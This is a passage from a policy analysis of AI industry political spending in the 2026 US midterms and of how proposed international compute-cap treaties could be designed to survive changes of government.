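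| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists: $612,000 against her afterwards | Buckhout lost the general election |

### What the midterms show about money

Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which made him the clearest target for Leading the Future. He finished second in his race for Congress, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at spending against candidates who support regulation.

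Graham might well have lost in South Carolina without any AI money in the race. Annie Andrews, her Democratic opponent, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, but Democrats did well across the country that night. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for them and 169 for Republicans. Stan notes that most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost.

Other rich donors did badly. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, as Gioino reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026). Rich people did not lose everything they cared about, since a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing.

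Win rates are a poor guide to a political committee's effect on elections, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake and put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Such spending may still make members of Congress grateful, even if it doesn't change how anyone votes in the election.

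Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so there were few cases in which AI money could have decided the outcome. Losses are much bigger when cryptocurrency and AI totals are combined, largely because cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

Election results also don't show which candidates kept quiet about AI because they feared becoming the next target, and nobody can count them. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

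Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They could vote against a data centre without choosing between parties. But these measures probably appear mainly where opposition is already strong, so a national vote would be closer.

### An industry on both sides

AI companies disagree about who should make the rules and how strict those rules should be. Leading the Future's backers want federal law to override state law. Anthropic wants stronger safeguards, and critics quoted in Citation Needed's *Public First* suspect it of promoting policies that would help its own business. Meta has its own political committees, which focus on state elections.

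The split also exists within companies. Public First's donors include a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026). These donations are much smaller than Brockman's, but they make it harder for a company to present its staff as united against regulation.

Although they disagree, Leading the Future and Public First both want American companies to build more powerful AI. Public First campaigns for safeguards and transparency, which a developer can provide while continuing to train larger models. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how either would react to a compute cap.

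### Who might defend a limit

Opponents of data centres are the strongest potential allies on this year's evidence. They have a visible target, live near one another and can win local votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races. But many of these opponents object to electricity bills, noise or water use, and would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. Their victories could slow AI by making computing scarcer, without giving anyone a reason to defend a treaty.

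Unions have members, money and experience fighting for the same policy over many years. The Teamsters have campaigned in several states for laws requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. A limit on how powerful models can become would protect some jobs, but existing models can already replace some union members, so unions usually ask for control over how employers use AI.

Parents' groups attract support from both parties. In September 2025, parents whose children had died after conversations with chatbots testified to the Senate. But companies can meet many of these groups' demands with age checks and safer products. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, agreed on a joint proposal for a California ballot measure after each had drafted its own.

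Religious and safety organisations come closest to wanting a limit on powerful AI itself. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. These groups can keep pressing the issue through several elections because their members' interest does not depend on a contract or a local building project. However, unlike a large union or employer, they cannot withhold something a government needs.

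Auditors and verification firms would have reason to defend the rules that give them work. But the Joint Commitment has only six signatories to audit, and auditors who depend on developers for their fees may prefer easy rules to strict ones.

Companies that gain from rules their rivals find costly, as DuPont hoped to with limits on CFCs, would have far more money to spend on defending a limit. But they will defend it only while it gives them an advantage.

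Parents, unions and neighbours of data centres could combine to pass a law and still disagree over keeping it. A government could give parents a child safety law, unions protection against dismissal and neighbours cheaper electricity, then quietly raise a compute cap that none of these groups had asked for.

### Whether industry opposition is decisive

Government policy is the best evidence that industry usually wins. According to the Brennan Center, the federal AI plan of July 2025 included many of industry lobbyists' points. The same year, as Nvidia's lobbying grew sevenfold, the government reversed its ban on selling advanced chips to China. But the administration already favoured fast AI development and might have done much of this without lobbyists, so the sequence of events alone doesn't show how much the lobbyists achieved.

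The industry could also easily afford to spend many times more on campaigns if Congress seriously considered a strict cap. Its super PACs' $79 million is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's spending commitments. Companies would also only need to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one. Congress has not passed a law limiting advanced AI in the three years since companies made their first pledges to the White House.

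Some politicians may give in to technology companies before anyone spends money to influence them. In 2020 Juleanna Glover, an adviser to chief executives, urged Joe Biden's campaign to have him call Elon Musk, who had begun to criticise Biden. The campaign ignored her, and four years later Musk became the largest donor in the presidential election, supporting Trump. Glover has since advised Democrats to leave the other technology giants alone, according to *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

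Still, the industry has not yet achieved its most important legislative aim, overriding state AI laws, which its allies have pursued since 2025. California and New York passed safety laws while AI lobbying was at record levels. Trump brought back federal supervision although Leading the Future's donors had spent heavily to elect candidates who wanted less of it.

The two sets of evidence are compatible because they concern different kinds of decision. Companies do well when officials settle a technical question that few voters follow, such as a chip licence or the start date of a European rule. They do worse when the question becomes a public fight, particularly if the industry is divided. Industry opposition is therefore more likely to weaken a commitment gradually than to get it openly repealed. Companies have the resources to keep asking for delays and weaker thresholds after others have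 stopped paying attention.

The industry's defeats are an unreliable guide to how it would fare against a strict limit, because no legislature has voted on one. The rules that passed mostly require developers to test, report and publish, which Anthropic can support without giving up its growth. A compute cap would threaten the sales Anthropic needs to pay for $895 billion of commitments. If Anthropic joined the other developers in opposing a cap, Public First would lose its largest known donor, and advocates of the cap would need another source of money on that scale.

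## Proposed AI agreements and the terms meant to make them last

The most detailed text for a treaty to cap AI training comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Finke asked the narrower question of how an agreement built around a compute cap should end.

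| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events; the leaving country gives up its large groups of AI chips | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Changing the cap | The United States and China must both agree | A new body proposes relaxation conditions, and the members must accept them |
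| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers | Left to other proposals |
| Domestic law | Each member empowers an agency and sets penalties for banned research | Nothing specified |
| Changes of government | Nothing | Nothing |

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Joe Biden's 2023 order. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

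The two designs differ most in how they handle disagreement among members. Under the draft treaty, the limits continue. Under Finke's terms, the new body has five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members accept none by then, they can agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Every five-year period includes at least one US presidential election, so a president who disliked the cap could end it by rejecting every condition and refusing the extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead, but that group would almost certainly include the United States.

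Finke would make exit fairly easy because a government that changes its mind about AI is more likely to cheat if it has no acceptable way out. Its partners would probably prefer a few months' warning to a secret breach.

Good relaxation conditions are also hard to write. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that wanted to lift a cap could choose the first test, which was easier for the AI to pass, and truthfully report that it had passed.

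### Weakening the draft treaty without leaving it

A new American president would inherit one of two seats on the draft treaty's Executive Council. The council decides by consensus, which Scher and colleagues count as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the same rule lets either government block stricter limits. The head of the treaty's technical body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

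The two governments must also agree on the budget, the choice of director-general and every challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). A president who wanted the treaty to fail could withhold money and block inspections without giving notice of withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. With two members, this rule would let either government order an inspection.

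The draft protects better against lenient inspectors because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each large training run. A new US government could not approve American companies' runs on its own.

Another version of the draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article XIV lets a majority of the executive council change technical definitions, so one hostile government might be unable to keep an outdated cap in place. Article XV has the same 12 months' notice. Majority voting would make the treaty easier to update, but the United States and China may refuse to join if other countries can outvote them.

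### Notice periods and idle chips

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre to house them. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

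That reasoning protects the country that leaves, but construction time is the wrong measure for protecting the countries that stay. A departing member that has spent years running permitted models already has data centres full of chips, and it can switch them to training on the day its notice ends.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would need about three hours, or 12 days for 10^26 operations. Real training is less efficient, and developers would first need to run experiments. But they could prepare the data and much of the software during the notice period.

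How much warning the other members need depends on whether they own large data centres. A partner with its own data centres can restart training at the same moment, which is why notice helped cooperation in the repeated game. Four months might therefore be enough between the United States and China. A member without large data centres would need at least four months to build one, plus time to get the chips.

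The draft treaty addresses idle chips by requiring a departing country to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or disable them under supervision, during its 12 months' notice. If the country later tries to build superintelligence, the other members may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

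These terms might deter a small country from leaving. But a US president elected on a promise to leave the treaty would be unlikely to send America's AI chips abroad when withdrawing, and threatening to bomb American data centres would risk nuclear war. The clause could also lead some senators to vote against the treaty.

Neither notice period is longer than a presidential term. A president who gave notice on taking office in January 2029 could withdraw by May under Finke's terms and by January 2030 under the draft treaty. Drafters could prohibit notice for the first few years, as the Paris Agreement did, but after that any new government could give notice as soon as it took office.

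Finke's survey misstates some of its precedents. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six. The United States and Russia finished extending New START two days before it would have expired, not a month before. In December 1934, Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. That was less than 13 years after it signed the treaty, not 24.

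The naval date matters most because Finke cites that treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause in some circumstances. The treaty's fixed term ran to the end of 1936, and Japan left at the first opportunity. By the time Japan gave notice, naval officers who opposed the limits had forced out many of the admirals who supported them. The fixed term delayed Japan's exit without changing what the new naval leadership wanted.

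North Korea exploited a different weakness in notice clauses. It suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, then claimed in 2003 that it had only that one day left to wait. An AI treaty should require a country that retracts its notice to give the full notice period again if it later decides to withdraw.

### How a fixed cap loosens over time

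The faster algorithms improve, the faster a compute cap becomes less restrictive. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a gain of about six times a year.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C operations will allow what would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. The table shows how much looser a fixed cap becomes, and how far a cap of 10^24 operations would have to be lowered after four years to keep the same effect.

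| Yearly gain in efficiency | Looser after 1 year | Looser after 4 years | Looser after 5 years | Equivalent cap after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 5 times | 8 times | 2 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3 times | 81 times | 243 times | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 6 times | 1,296 times | 7,776 times | 7.7 × 10^20 |

At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^24 operations would, after one four-year presidential term, allow models that would originally have taken about 1.3 × 10^27. By the end of Finke's five years, the cap would be almost 7,800 times looser, even if nobody had met any of the conditions for relaxing it.

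Keeping the cap equally strict would mean halving it about every four and a half months. Under the draft treaty, each lasting cut needs American and Chinese approval, so a new government in either country could undo the treaty's effect by not approving further cuts.

Repeated cuts also have a practical limit. At the sixfold rate, the cap would fall below 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in about two and a half years. After four years, 16 H100 chips, a number the draft lets people own without monitoring, could reach the new cap in about half a day. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too.

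This is why their draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a single idea can greatly weaken a cap. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

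A research ban would depend heavily on who was in office. A new government could stop prosecuting violations, and foreigners would find that harder to notice than a new data centre. American courts have never settled whether the government can restrict research that private companies produce themselves.

The arithmetic may exaggerate how fast a cap would loosen, because the cap could itself slow progress in algorithms. Developers test many improvements in large training runs, which the cap would prohibit, and investors might spend less on the research. If progress slowed to a 1.5-fold gain each year, a cap would loosen only about fivefold in four years.

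A cap on computing power could also speed up research into using it efficiently, because companies that cannot use more would gain more from efficiency. AI can also increasingly help with this research, which Scher and Thiergart say could speed it up. Nobody knows the net effect, since no government has imposed such a cap. But even if efficiency improved threefold a year, half the sixfold rate, the limit would loosen 81-fold in one four-year presidential term. Unless a cap slowed research dramatically, governments would need to lower it regularly.

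### Automatic tightening

A treaty could reduce the damage from inaction by lowering its cap on computing automatically. Each year, a technical body would measure how much less computing a developer needs to reach a fixed standard of ability, and the cap would fall by the same proportion unless the members voted to stop it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments had to vote each time they wanted to speed up the cuts. A government that opposed automatic cuts would have to win a vote to stop them or openly leave the treaty.

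Automatic cuts would help most when a new government is distracted, divided or under steady pressure from lobbyists. They would not stop a government determined to leave, and might encourage it to do so, because the limit on its companies would look stricter every year.

The measurement would be a constant source of dispute. After four years, caps based on threefold and sixfold yearly gains would differ by a factor of 16. If the technical body overestimated progress, it would ban models the treaty was supposed to allow and give companies a good argument for repeal. A maximum yearly cut would limit the harm from a bad estimate, but the cap would in effect loosen whenever progress outpaced that maximum.

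### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments could also build the limits into AI hardware. *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that sits with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could block training runs above a cap, and it would accept new rules only if a specified group of governments had digitally signed them.

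The design is unusually good at withstanding a sudden change of leader. If a new president announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, American chips would still enforce the old limits. To escape them, the country would have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react.

The rules could also expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set might last three months, after which the chips would lock unless they received an update. That would prevent a government from keeping an outdated cap in place by refusing to sign a stricter one. But it would also let one government shut down everybody's chips, so they propose letting some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

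This compromise fails with only two signatories. If one signature is enough for an extension, either country can keep the old rules forever. If an extension requires both, either can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. A third signatory would let two overrule one, but the United States and China would have to trust it with that power.

Secret cheating is a more serious problem. A country that learned how to bypass the security processors could train freely while its rivals' chips still enforced the limits, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release their chips from the limits. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that uses the chips only to verify compliance would probably be more stable, because each side could respond as soon as it caught the other cheating.

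They also estimate that two rivals would prefer to stay in an agreement when a race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to leave has at most a 75 percent chance of winning.

A simplified calculation with these numbers values the existing balance at 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Leaving is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. If a catastrophe is worse than losing, staying is better. But for a new president who values winning at 2 instead of 1.5, leaving is worth 1.35. An election can therefore make an agreement unstable even if the technology and the balance of power stay the same.

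Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions of the hardware that could withstand attacks by capable governments. A treaty signed before those versions are ready would have to rely on inspectors, possibly through its first change of president.

### Giving other countries control over the chips

Scher and colleagues mention several stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could require regular licences from several countries to keep working. Or governments could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if the owner left the treaty.

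Patell and Guest examine a version of the last idea, in which the United States would keep many of its chips abroad and use them remotely. If a new president broke the US promise not to threaten other countries' survival, the United States could lose those chips.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties. If the host returned the chips on a fixed date, a government could wait for that date and then break its promise, so the chips would have to stay abroad indefinitely. The number of chips is also hard to choose, because enough to deter a future government might be more than the current one would agree to. And a country with very powerful AI might be able to take its chips back by force.

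Changes of government abroad create another risk. A new leader in the host country could seize the chips during an unrelated trade dispute, and a new Chinese or American leader could use a shutdown switch during one. This threat would become more dangerous as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend more on AI. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

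### Benefits that end on exit

Benefit sharing would give governments something to lose by leaving. The draft treaty would let only members own large numbers of AI chips, and would normally allow sales between members but not to outsiders. Members could also share computing power and access to permitted models. Hospitals, universities and companies that relied on this access would have a reason to oppose a leader who wanted to leave.

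Benefits give countries more reason to stay in an agreement if other members provide them continuously. A country that receives a copy of a model can keep using it after leaving, but it loses access to a service that runs in another member's data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller countries could also share a vote on the rules, which they would presumably lose if they left.

Benefit sharing gives the least incentive to stay in an agreement to the countries whose participation matters most, the United States and China. They would supply most of the models and chips, so neither would lose much access by leaving. They might lose customers, but Finke notes that it is uncertain whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with countries without it. Sharing could also create opposition in the United States, where a candidate could campaign against giving American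 technology away.

### National laws before the treaty takes effect

The draft treaty requires members to pass penalties for banned research, but not before the treaty takes effect. A stricter version would take effect only after every member had written the cap into its own law. An American president who left the treaty would still have to enforce the cap until Congress repealed it, as with the ozone rules in the Clean Air Act. Like other statutes, such a law would add little protection in China or under a British government with a solid majority.

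Passing the law first could also take longer than the supportive government stays in office. And if the other main power left the treaty, the law would hold back only the country that still obeyed it. Congress could suspend the cap if that happened, but a president who wanted the cap gone could try to provoke the other side into leaving.

A law's wording can also fail to cover later technology. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 war powers bill that covered combat operations lasting more than a week and carried out by members of the armed forces. A first strike with AI weapons might involve no troops and end sooner. Similarly, a law that counts only the computation used in training would miss improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Congress would have to keep amending the law.

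### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not currently want their treaty, but they think leaders should have a text ready in case an alarming event changes that. A prepared text could shorten the time between agreement and ratification, when a change of leader can easily stop a treaty.

The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident shows that governments can reach an agreement quickly after a crisis when some of the groundwork is already done. The accident happened in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But reporting accidents places little burden on governments, and negotiators would find it much harder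 to agree on a cap on a valuable technology in five months.

Scher and colleagues also list work that could start now, such as locating AI chips and developing ways to monitor them. They sketch a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, moves on to communication channels and information exchanges, and only later reaches binding limits. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. A gradual approach is easier to begin, but it also makes it easier for a new government to stop before the next step.

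A treaty drafted in advance may not fit the next crisis. For example, one written to prevent superintelligence might do little about a cyberattack by an existing model. A treaty adopted in alarm could also lose support once the alarm fades.

Aarne and Petrie describe rules that suit this pattern. Governments would impose strict limits after an incident and could afterwards only loosen them, so each later government would know the rules could not become more burdensome. However, better algorithms could make the remaining limits too weak, and nobody could tighten them.

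### Which failure each term addresses

| Term | Type of failure it addresses | How a later government could still defeat the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Long notice period | Sudden withdrawal | Give notice early in its term |
| Surrender of chips on exit | Withdrawal followed by a quick restart | Leave and keep the chips |
| Limits that continue until members agree to relax them | Expiry | Withdraw |
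| Precise relaxation conditions | Reinterpretation | Choose or accept a weak test |
| Automatic tightening | Outdated thresholds | Dispute the measurements or withdraw |
| Inspections that one member cannot block | Non-enforcement | Refuse entry or withhold funding |
| Rules built into chips | Sudden withdrawal and non-enforcement | Make unrestricted chips or secretly bypass the controls |
| Foreign control over chips | Withdrawal | Build a separate supply of chips or retake them by force |
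| Benefit sharing | Withdrawal | Replace the benefits with its own AI |
| National laws passed first | No domestic law; withdrawal by a president alone | Repeal the law or stop updating it |
| Treaty drafted before a crisis | Failure to ratify before leaders change | Withdraw once the alarm fades |
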